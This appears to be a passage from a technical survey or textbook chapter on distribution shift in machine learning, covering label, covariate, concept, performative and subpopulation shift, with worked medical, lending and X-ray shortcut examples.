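The confusion-matrix method works only if the matrix is invertible, meaning that different base rates lead to different patterns of predictions. If a model flags 30% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, it will flag 30% of any population, so the count can't be used to estimate prevalence. With many outcomes, the same problem arises when the model never predicts a rare illness or can't tell two illnesses apart. Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions, or merging the illnesses and estimating their combined frequency.

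A better model can't always solve the problem, because the input distributions of the different outcomes must be linearly independent (*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, 2025). Suppose the X-rays of patients with illness C look exactly like an equal mixture of X-rays from patients with illnesses A and B. Then no method can use the X-rays to tell a rise in C from a rise of the same total size split equally between A and B.

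Every outcome in deployment must also have occurred in training. Otherwise, patients with a new disease would be counted under the known diseases it resembles.

The more serious risk is that symptoms change. Suppose prevalence is 40%, but a milder strain has reduced the model's sensitivity from 90% to 70%. The model flags 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 5% = 31% of patients, and the clinic, still assuming 90% sensitivity, calculates a prevalence of (0.31 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 31%. This estimate looks plausible. It would be impossible (below zero or above 100%) only if the model flagged fewer than 5% of patients or more than 90%. A small deviation from that range can be chance, but a large one means that the assumed error rates no longer hold.

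The way symptoms appear in medical records may change quite often. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) point out in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that a disease is often a group of subtypes, some easier to recognise than others, and that the mix of subtypes varies from place to place. Hospitals also differ in which tests they order, when they order them and what equipment they use, so two hospitals can record different data for equally ill patients.

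Inputs richer than a single prediction allow a partial check of the label-shift assumption. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the training inputs by the estimated ratios of base rates and comparing them with the new inputs. Under label shift the two should match, apart from sampling error. A clear mismatch is evidence against label shift, but a match doesn't prove it. New labels are stronger evidence. A clinic that has a proposed correction but too few unlabelled patients to estimate one can test the proposal against confirmed diagnoses as they arrive. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives a method for checking whether the correction is consistent with those diagnoses, but the method doesn't measure the size of the shift.

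### Causes and effects

A developer who sees only new inputs must assume either label shift or covariate shift. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) base the choice on the direction of causation. Prediction is causal when the inputs cause the label, as when a model uses a cell's DNA sequence to predict how the cell will splice genetic material. It is anticausal when the label causes the inputs. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7, and a model that reads the digit infers the cause from its effect.

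They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect doesn't depend on how common the cause is. If the inputs cause the label, P(X) can change while P(Y|X) stays the same, which is covariate shift. If the label causes the inputs, P(Y) can change while P(X|Y) stays the same, which is label shift. The mechanism can still change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, so knowing the causal direction makes the corresponding assumption more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

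The choice can matter a great deal. In the example above, the model flagged 13.5% of patients in training and flags 39% now. Treating the flag as the only input, the two assumptions lead to different conclusions from the same data:

| | Training | Now, assuming covariate shift | Now, assuming label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | 13.5% | 39% | 39% |
| Risk if flagged | 66.7% | 66.7% | 92.3% |
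| Risk if not flagged | 1.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Prevalence | 10% | 26.7% | 40% |

If the flag reflects symptoms and there is an outbreak, the right-hand column is the natural choice. But the flag might instead mean that a person drank from a contaminated well. If more people now drink from it and the water is no more dangerous than before, each drinker's risk is still 66.7%, and 26.7% of people are ill. Of 100 flagged people whose true diagnosis is known, about 67 would be ill under covariate shift and 92 under label shift, so even a small labelled sample would usually show which shift has occurred.

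The label-shift and covariate-shift assumptions can both hold when the inputs determine the label with certainty. Every risk is then 0% or 100%, and a change in the base rate doesn't alter it. The textbook section *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends label-shift methods in such cases, because labels are usually much simpler than inputs.

### When the direction is unclear

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, test whether an imaging task is causal or anticausal by asking if digitally editing the image before it was labelled would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change a label that came from a biopsy. The cancer causes both the biopsy result and the appearance of the skin, so they treat the task as anticausal. If a dermatologist labels the same photographs by eye, editing them could change the labels,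 and the task is causal.

Some labels fall in between. A radiologist's report depends on the image, but perhaps also on blood tests that the model never sees. An expert's visual diagnoses may match biopsy results so closely that the diagnoses could serve as a proxy for the disease itself. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single correct answer, and ask researchers to state their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

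Many medical models also use both causes and effects of a disease as inputs. A model for heart attacks might use diet and exercise, which affect the risk, together with chest pain and enzymes released by dying heart muscle, which are consequences. If people's diets worsen, heart attacks become more common, and the people who have them have worse diets than before. P(X|Y) therefore changes, even if heart attacks cause chest pain as often as they used to.

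### Factorizable joint shift

It would be convenient to allow for both kinds of shift and let the data decide. Factorizable joint shift is an attempt to do this. It assumes that the ratio of the new joint distribution to the old one is a product of two functions, one of the inputs and one of the label:

P_dep(x,y) / P_train(x,y) = g(x) · b(y)

In factorizable joint shift, the probability of each combination of features and outcome is multiplied by a factor g that depends only on the features and a factor b that depends only on the outcome. If b is constant, this is covariate shift, and if g is constant, it is label shift. Tasche (2026) shows in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that every factorizable joint shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, for numerical outcomes as well as categories. For example, an outbreak might make flu more common (label shift),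 after which a clinic asks people with a fever to come in and everyone else to stay home (covariate shift).

Tasche (2022) proved in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* that the new inputs don't fully determine g and b without deployment labels or further assumptions. With two outcomes, the shift multiplies every patient's odds of illness by the same factor, b(ill)/b(healthy), and g then adjusts the inputs to match what the clinic observes. In the example, a factor of 1 gives a prevalence of 26.7% (the covariate-shift answer), 3 gives 35.5%, 6 gives 40% (the label-shift answer), and 20 gives 49.6%. All four are consistent with the model flagging exactly 39% of patients. Tasche's result for two outcomes implies that any prevalence strictly between 0% and 100% can fit the new inputs, provided the original risks are never exactly 0% or 100%.

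The researchers who introduced factorizable joint shift proposed a way to estimate it from unlabelled data. Tasche argues that their method implicitly assumes covariate shift, which would explain why it tended to find covariate shift. Getting the prevalence from an outside source, such as a national statistics office, would help much more, because with two outcomes and informative inputs, the prevalence determines the factor and therefore every patient's corrected risk.

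Another option is to limit what can change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers a disease whose frequency changes differently by age, while its symptoms stay the same among ill people of a given age. The ordinary label shift assumption fails here if age is an input, because an outbreak among the elderly raises the average age of the ill. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the label and a few inputs to change together, and proves that unlabelled data can identify the shift if the remaining inputs differ enough across combinations of the label and those few inputs. For example, if young people with the disease and old people without it have the same symptoms, and the records omit age, which group has grown can't be determined from a count of those symptoms.

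## Concept shift: the rule linking inputs to outcomes changes

In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the best prediction for a given input changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the distribution of inputs stays the same. Later work mostly applies the term to any change in P(Y|X), even if the input distribution changes too, and this section does the same.

The corrections for covariate shift and label shift each rely on one part of the joint distribution staying fixed. Under concept shift, there is no such part to rely on, so a developer needs either new labels or some knowledge of what caused the change.

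### Where a changed rule comes from

A bank that predicts which borrowers will default can run into concept shift in at least four ways:

- **Behaviour changes.** Borrowers who used to repay loans before anything else start paying their phone bills first, so people with the same income and debts default more often.
- **The label changes.** The bank used to record a default after 90 days without payment and now does so after 60. Borrowers behave as before, but more of them count as defaulters.
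- **An unrecorded variable moves.** Applicants look the same on paper but differ in something the form doesn't ask about.
- **People react to the model.** The bank's predictions affect what it charges, and what it charges affects who defaults.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, name measurement error, user behaviour and unrecorded factors as causes of such changes. The remedy depends on the cause. If only the definition of default has changed, the bank can use its old payment records to relabel every loan under the 60-day rule and retrain without waiting for new data. If borrowers' behaviour has changed, the old records are misleading and the bank has to collect new ones.

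### A variable nobody recorded

Suppose a group of applicants have identical forms, and the form doesn't ask whether their employer has furloughed them (put them on temporary leave), as many employers did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Employed applicants in this group have a 2% risk of default and furloughed ones a 10% risk. The risk that the bank observes is an average of the two:

P(default | form) = P(employed | form) × 2% + P(furloughed | form) × 10%

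If 5% of the group are furloughed, the group's default rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%. If the furloughed share rises to 40%, the rate becomes 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 10% = 5.2%. A model that was perfectly calibrated before the change would predict 24 defaults per 1,000 such loans, but 52 would occur.

The risks for employed and furloughed people haven't changed. If the form had asked about furlough, this would have been covariate shift, and the bank could have given each furloughed borrower in its old data a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8. Even without asking, it could calculate the new risk if it knew both groups' risks and got the new furloughed share from another source, such as a survey of employers.

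Cai and colleagues created such a case by training a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, leaving out education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

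Outside such experiments, developers don't know in advance which variable is missing. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was 10.3 percentage points less accurate in Puerto Rico than in California. Using labelled data from both places, they fitted a separate model to each and looked for the people on whom the two models disagreed most. These were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. The researchers suspected that language mattered in those jobs, and when they added English proficiency from the same census survey, the drop in accuracy shrank to 2.1 points.

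The same variable made no significant difference when Liu and colleagues moved the model from California to South Dakota. The search also needed labels from Puerto Rico and some knowledge of the place. They present it as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a navigation app predicts a clear road, sends drivers there and causes a traffic jam.

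People can also change their inputs in response to a model. If applicants learn that it favours people with several credit cards, some will open more cards without becoming any more likely to repay. The default rate among people with several cards then rises. Researchers call this strategic classification, a special case of performative prediction.

To describe these effects, let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that it produces:

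PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z = (X,Y) drawn from D(θ)

Developers usually respond to a changed distribution by retraining. In repeated risk minimisation, they fit each new model to the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Suppose the bank's pricing makes the true default rate equal to 2% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank predicts 2%, then 3% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 3%, and 3.5% default. After the next retraining, 3.75% default, and the predictions gradually approach 4%, where they match the outcomes. If the true rate were instead 2% plus 1.5 times the predicted rate, the same initial prediction of 2% would lead to default rates of 5%, then 9.5%, then about 16%, and the predictions would not converge.

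Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data it produces would not change it, as with the model that predicts 4%. They give conditions under which retraining converges to a stable model with nearly the lowest possible loss. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant that adds regularisation to prevent large jumps from one model to the next. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any online algorithm with "sublinear regret", meaning its average loss per round ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model on the same data.

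A stable model can still perform badly. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes stable models from performatively optimal ones, which minimise PR(θ) itself and so account for how the data will change in response to the model. The optimal model's risk is never higher than the stable model's, and it can be much lower.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining leads to the worst possible model. This happens when ε, the sensitivity of the data to the model, lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. γ measures how sharply the loss curves, and β measures how much a change in the data alters the loss's slope.

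A simple example has γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.8. A video site chooses a setting θ between −1 (all music) and 1 (all sport), and its users' average taste z moves to 0.8θ. The site's loss is θ²/2 − zθ. Retraining treats z as fixed, so it sets θ = z to minimize the loss. Starting from 0.5, the site moves to 0.4, then 0.32, and approaches 0. But taste follows the setting, so the true loss is θ²/2 − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at −1 and 1. Each round of retraining raises the true loss, even though each new setting is the best one for the latest data.

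The optimal model may not be desirable either. In this example, the site reaches the optimum by turning its users into sport fans or music fans, which benefits the site but perhaps not the users.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal a changed rule

Suppose the bank has old loans with known outcomes and new applications without outcomes. In world A, the furloughed share among identical-looking applicants is still 5%, so their risk is 2.4%. In world B the share is 40% and the risk is 5.2%. The forms have the same distribution in both worlds. With independent cases, the probability of all the data that the bank can see is

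∏ᵢ P_train(xᵢ, yᵢ) × ∏ⱼ P_dep(xⱼ)

The first product covers the old loans and the second covers the new applications. The worlds differ only in P_dep(y|x), which doesn't appear in this formula, so each possible dataset has the same probability in both. Any procedure applied to the data, even one that makes random choices, therefore gives each result with the same probability in both worlds. An alarm that goes off 90% of the time in world B also goes off 90% of the time in world A, where nothing is wrong.

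The same holds for estimates. The risks in the two worlds differ by 5.2 − 2.4 = 2.8 percentage points, so any estimate is off by at least 1.4 points in one of them, however many applications the bank collects. For a classifier, the worst case is a world B in which every label is reversed. The classifier's error rates in the two worlds then add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

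The argument only works if both worlds are possible. The label-shift assumption rules out most alternatives, so methods based on it can estimate a new base rate from unlabelled inputs. New labels can also distinguish the two worlds. Among 1,000 loans to these applicants that have ended in repayment or default, the bank would expect about 24 defaults in world A and 52 in world B, a gap much too large to be chance. But the bank may have to wait years for the loans to end.

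### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can do after a shift. For any classifier h in a family H, and leaving aside sampling error,

err_dep(h) ≤ err_train(h) + ½d + λ

The terms have the following meanings:

- **err_dep(h) and err_train(h)** are the classifier's error rates on the deployment and training distributions.
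- **d** measures how far apart the inputs are, as far as this family of classifiers is concerned. For any two classifiers in H, one can compare how often they disagree in training with how often they disagree in deployment. The largest such difference, multiplied by two, is d. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs.
- **λ** is the lowest total of training error and deployment error that any single classifier in H can achieve. The classifier that achieves it is h*.

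The proof starts from the fact that whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The deployment error of h is therefore at most err_dep(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in deployment. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement in training, by the definition of d. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement in training is at most err_train(h) + err_train(h*). Adding these up gives the bound, because err_train(h*) + err_dep(h*) = λ.

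λ reflects changes in the rule. If the inputs stay the same and every label is reversed, any classifier's error rates on the two distributions add up to 100%, so λ = 1. Estimating λ requires deployment labels, as the two-worlds argument implies. λ can also be large when the rule hasn't changed, if the classifier family is too simple to do well on both distributions.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose 5% of patients under 60 and 20% of older patients have an illness, and older patients make up 20% of cases in training and 70% in deployment. A classifier that can use only the age group does best by calling everyone healthy. It is wrong 8% of the time in training and 15.5% in deployment, so λ, the sum of the two, is 23.5%. Two classifiers that differ only on older patients disagree on 20% of training cases and 70% of deployment cases, so ½d is 50%. The bound is then 8% + 50% + 23.5% = 81.5%,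 more than five times the actual deployment error. The full theorem also has a term for estimating d from a sample. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, this term adds about 26 points and takes the bound past 100%.

Ben-David and colleagues also give a version that replaces λ with the average difference between the two rules, |f_train(x) − f_dep(x)|, where f(x) is the probability of a positive label. They expected this difference to be small in practice and focused on measuring the change in inputs.

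### What an unchanged rule does not guarantee

Without labels from deployment or further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee success unless both d and λ are small. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that an unchanged rule and similar inputs are not enough for a guarantee, and neither are an unchanged rule and the existence of a classifier that does well on both distributions.

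In one of their examples, with the numbers changed, the training inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, all labeled 0, and the deployment inputs are the even numbers from 0 to 1,998, all labeled 1. The rule "even numbers get a 1" holds throughout, so this is covariate shift. The two sets of inputs also look almost the same, because any interval contains nearly equal shares of each. Among classifiers that predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, one fits the training data perfectly and another fits the deployment data perfectly. But any threshold that fits the training data perfectly gets at least 999 of the 1,000 deployment inputs wrong.

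The example fails because an unchanged rule constrains predictions only for inputs that occur in both samples. Giving every missing number a tiny probability would make the two sets of inputs overlap but change almost nothing. The same photograph almost never occurs twice, so assuming that the rule is unchanged means little for photographs unless similar ones also tend to have similar labels.

The same paper describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, yet importance weighting greatly improves the classifier in one and makes it much worse in the other. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly shows that, under covariate shift, guarantees need either strong prior knowledge about the task or an impractically large training sample.

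### Measuring both shifts together

Two rules can be compared input by input only at inputs that occur in both datasets. If every training applicant is aged 30 or 40 and every new applicant is 32 or 42, |f_train(x) − f_dep(x)| has no definite value at any age.

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) avoids this by comparing each training input with nearby deployment inputs. It uses optimal transport, a method for matching two distributions at the lowest total distance. In the example, optimal transport pairs 30 with 32 and 40 with 42. The covariate shift is the average distance within pairs, here two years. The concept shift is the average difference in outcomes within pairs. If the default risks were 2% and 4% in training and are 5% and 7% now, the concept shift is three percentage points. The full method adds a small term that makes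 the matching unique.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, their 2026 version, develops this into a bound of the following form:

err_dep(h) ≤ err_train(h) + A × covariate shift + B × concept shift

Here A reflects how quickly the loss can change as the input changes, and B how quickly it can change as the true label changes. A model whose predictions change sharply between similar inputs has a large A, which makes the bound looser. The 2010 bound applies to two-class classification, whereas this one also covers regression and many other losses. Developers can estimate all its terms from data, but estimating the concept shift requires labels from deployment, so the method can measure damage only after it has happened.

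The paired measure also counts differences that aren't concept shift in the usual sense. If default risk rises by 0.2 points with each year of age, a two-year gap adds 0.4 points to the measured concept shift even if the rule is the same. With the odd and even numbers, every close pair has opposite labels, so the measure is at its maximum although the rule never changed. This may be an advantage for a developer, because the classifier fails in that case as badly as it would if the rule had changed.

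### How much of the loss comes from a changed rule

Cai and colleagues developed a way to divide a model's loss of accuracy between changed inputs and a changed rule. They compare the rules on a "shared" distribution S, made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in training and deployment, its density in S is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Let R_train(x) and R_dep(x) be the model's expected error on input x under the old and new rules. The increase in error is then the sum of three differences:

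1. E_S[R_train] − E_train[R_train], the effect of moving from the training inputs to the shared ones under the old rule
2. E_S[R_dep] − E_S[R_train], the effect of changing the rule on the shared inputs
3. E_dep[R_dep] − E_S[R_dep], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the deployment inputs under the new rule

In the earlier example of a diagnostic model, older patients go from 20% of cases to 70% at the new site. They are also frailer there, so the model's error rate for them rises from 20% to 30%, while the rate for younger patients stays at 5%. The shared distribution has 42% older patients. Overall error is 8% at the original site, 11.2% on the shared distribution with the old error rates, 15.4% on the shared distribution with the new rates, and 22.5% at the new site. The changed rule therefore accounts for 4.2 points of the 14.5-point increase.

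The loss could reasonably be split in other ways. The rule change accounts for 7 points when measured on the deployment patients but only 2 points on the training patients, so its share of the loss could be anywhere from 14% to 48%. Cai and colleagues found that other definitions of the shared distribution led to similar conclusions in their data. Still, the percentages are best read as rough guides. The method also needs some overlap between the training and deployment inputs, and enough deployment labels to measure the error.

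Its results were sensible where Cai and colleagues knew the cause. The table shows the accuracy lost in each case, in percentage points, with standard errors of about one point or less.

| | More of the harder shared inputs | Changed rule | Inputs rarer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment, trained only on people up to 25, used on everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
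| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, features trained to look alike | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the satellite task, models trained on images from before 2013 classified land use in images from 2016 and later. Here "rule" means the link between the label and the features that the network had learned. The last row shows DANN, a method that trains a network so that its features look the same in the training and deployment data. It greatly reduced the loss from changed inputs, but the new features no longer predicted the label in the same way, and overall accuracy didn't improve. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* explains that features can match overall while the features belonging to each class change, so matched features and low training error do not guarantee success.

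Liu and colleagues applied the same decomposition on a larger scale. From five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic, they studied 169 pairs of training and deployment settings in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In most pairs, the two settings were different states or cities. For each pair, they decomposed the accuracy loss of the best configuration of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. The changed rule accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. In their introduction, they say the changed rule was the main factor in 80% of pairs, but they don't explain the difference.

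They also picked out seven settings to show the range, including one drop smaller than eight points:

| Prediction and move | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from changed rule | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 7 |
| Income over $50,000, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9 |
| Moved home in the past year, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 21 |
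| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 18 |
| Severe road accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 47 |
| Public health insurance, New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 18 |
| Income over $50,000, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 9 |

The last setting is artificial because Liu and colleagues resampled the data to change the age mix. In the five moves between places, the effect of the changed rule was far larger than the small term Ben-David and colleagues had expected. Liu and colleagues suspect missing variables are the reason. The table fits this loosely, since the two moves with the fewest inputs have the highest shares, but five different tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

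It is less clear how widely the finding applies. Liu and colleagues selected pairs with large drops, so their study doesn't show how often rules change when the drop is small. They got a different result when they compared demographic groups in five widely used datasets, only two of which were in the main study. A model trained on the largest group, such as white men, did nearly as well on the smallest group, such as non-white women, as the best model trained on the smallest group. Liu and colleagues also expect changed rules to be rarer for images and text, because people usually assign those labels by looking at the input. The ordinary satellite model is consistent with that, but it is only one case.

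In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023, revised 2025), Wang, Liu and colleagues extended the study to eight datasets and 45 methods and again found that concept shift was the most common kind of shift. This is a weak replication because it comes from the same team and has only 172 pairs, three more than before.

### Mixed shifts

Five of the six natural shifts in Liu and colleagues' seven settings combined changes in the inputs with changes in the rule, although Moreno-Torres and colleagues had believed that the two rarely changed together. The exception was the taxi data, where the loss of accuracy was attributed entirely to a change in the rule, though the inputs may also have changed without affecting the model's error.

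The description of mixed shifts as "impossible to solve" is accurate only when a developer has just unlabelled inputs and assumes nothing about the change. In Puerto Rico, where both the inputs and the rule had changed, adding English proficiency removed most of the loss. Factorizable joint shift, which combines label shift with covariate shift, can be solved when there are two possible outcomes and the new base rate is known.

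The name for a shift also depends on which inputs are recorded, as with the furloughs. It is therefore more useful for a developer to ask which probabilities have likely stayed the same than to decide which category fits.

### Five components in reinforcement learning

The categories fit less well when a model's actions determine what data it sees next. In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a warehouse robot learns by trial and error. At each step the world is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the joint distribution of these five quantities into five components, any of which can change:

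p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|o) · p(s′|s, a) · p(r|s, a, s′)

| Component | Example of a change for a warehouse robot |
|---|---|
| Initial state, p(s) | It starts its shift in a different aisle |
| Observation, p(o\|s) | Dust covers its camera |
| Policy implementation, p(a\|o) | A worn motor carries out its commands only partly |
| Transition, p(s′\|s, a) | The floor is wet, and the same turn of the wheels moves it less far |
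| Reward, p(r\|s, a, s′) | Its operator starts to penalise damaged parcels |

A change in the initial state resembles covariate shift, while a change in transitions or rewards resembles concept shift. But a robot that slips on a wet floor ends up in places it rarely visited in training, so a change in transitions soon changes the inputs as well. The robot's inputs also change when it learns a new route, but Wibowo and colleagues don't count this as a shift in any component, because the world and the robot's machinery work as before.

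They also record whether a change happens between training and deployment, during use, or both. In small grid-world experiments with three standard learning algorithms, the ranking depended on which component changed, and no algorithm was best in every case. None of the earlier studies they selected for comparison had tested a change in observations or in policy implementation. A claim that an agent is "robust to distribution shift" may therefore be based on tests of only one or two components.

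In these experiments, the researchers knew which component had changed because they had changed it themselves. Identifying the changed component from an agent's experience alone remains an open problem. If the robot starts moving eight centimetres when commanded to move ten, its recorded positions can't show whether the cause is the motor or the floor, but a sensor on the wheels could.

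## Changed group proportions and shortcuts

In subpopulation shift, the same groups appear in training and in use, but in different proportions. If P_g is the distribution of cases within group g, and q_g is that group's share of the data, the whole distribution is a mixture:

P(X,Y) = Σ_g q_g · P_g(X,Y)

The shares change and each P_g stays the same. If the inputs show which group a case belongs to, as with the older patients who went from 20% of cases to 70%, this is covariate shift. If the groups are the outcomes, it is label shift. Groups can also combine an outcome with another attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) points out that often neither assumption holds for such groups.

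High average accuracy can hide poor accuracy in a small group, as when a model is correct on 99% of cases in a common group but 60% in a rare one.

| | Common group's share | Rare group's share | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95% | 5% | 97% |
| Rare group grows | 80% | 20% | 91% |
| Equal groups | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Proportions almost reversed | 10% | 90% | 64% |

The average can't fall below 60%, the accuracy in the worst group, no matter how the groups' shares change. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy alongside the average. Reporting it also helps them check whether a model treats small groups fairly.

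This floor applies only to groups in the training data. When a group first appears in deployment, overlap fails and the model's accuracy on that group has not been measured.

### How a shortcut forms

Models often fail on a small group because they have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test images, half the birds of each type are on each background.

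A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly. If a rule that used only the bird's shape classified 90% correctly, ordinary training would favour the background rule because training minimises average error.

A network can use both the bird's shape and the background, but the background still strongly affects its prediction. If the two types of bird were equally common, a water background would multiply the odds of a waterbird by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If a blurry shape favoured a landbird by 10 to 1, the combined odds would still favour a waterbird by 19 to 10. Waterbird is the best possible guess on the training distribution, because 66% of such images show waterbirds.

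Backgrounds are probably also easier to learn than birds. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, the network had an average accuracy of 93.8% (weighted by the training proportions) but only 6.7% in its worst group. A rule that used only the background would have scored 95% and 0%. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, but only 60.0% of new images in its worst group. A large network can memorise a few dozen exceptions, and once its training error is zero, further training does little to make it rely more on the bird.

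How much accuracy the background rule loses depends on how much the link between background and bird changes. If backgrounds became random, the rule would be right half the time, and if the link reversed, only 5% of the time. The shape rule would be right 90% of the time in both cases, so a shift can change which rule is more accurate.

### Covid-19 classifiers that recognised the source of an image

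Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks relied on (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

They built their first dataset in the usual way, taking positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific articles and websites, and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, a situation the researchers call worst-case confounding. For their second dataset, they took both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain, though from separate collections that covered different hospitals and periods.

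| Training data | AUROC on held-out images from the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the second lost about 60%. Simpler models transferred no better. The two datasets also defined a positive case differently, since published X-rays tend to show visible disease while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. But when DeGrave and colleagues retrained on Valencia images and counted as positive only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19, the AUROC on the other dataset was still only 0.74.

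The researchers then edited images to test for shortcuts. X-rays carry a small marker that shows the patient's left or right side, and its style varies by source. In one pair of images, swapping the markers raised the negative image's predicted probability of Covid-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 0.8%. Changing random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. These are single examples, but maps of the pixels that most influenced the networks often highlighted markers and shoulders in other images.

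Testing a network at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that work at both the old and new hospitals. The researchers showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either dataset, so a network that used sex to predict Covid-19 in one dataset might keep its accuracy when tested on the other. They inferred, but did not directly measure, that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. In an article from the Allen School (2021), DeGrave said it was "safe to assume" that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

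Knowing where an image came from can help a lot in predicting its label. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate of their hospital system gave an AUROC of 0.861.

Careful data collection can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A model described in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) was trained on positive and negative cases from the same hospitals. Its AUROC of 0.82 on later patients there was far below 0.99, but it barely fell on three outside datasets, where it ranged from 0.79 to 0.82.

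### Diversity shift and correlation shift

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways new data can differ from the training data. In diversity shift, the new inputs come from a region that the training data didn't cover, while the process that produces the labels stays the same. In correlation shift, the link between a shortcut and the label changes. In the paper's example, the true rule is Y = cos(X), but a second feature C equals Y throughout training. A model can copy C and ignore X, but it then fails when C no longer matches Y.

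Waterbirds is a case of correlation shift, and a group absent from training is a case of diversity shift. Both probably affected the Covid-19 networks at a new hospital, where the markers differed from those in training and no longer indicated the diagnosis.

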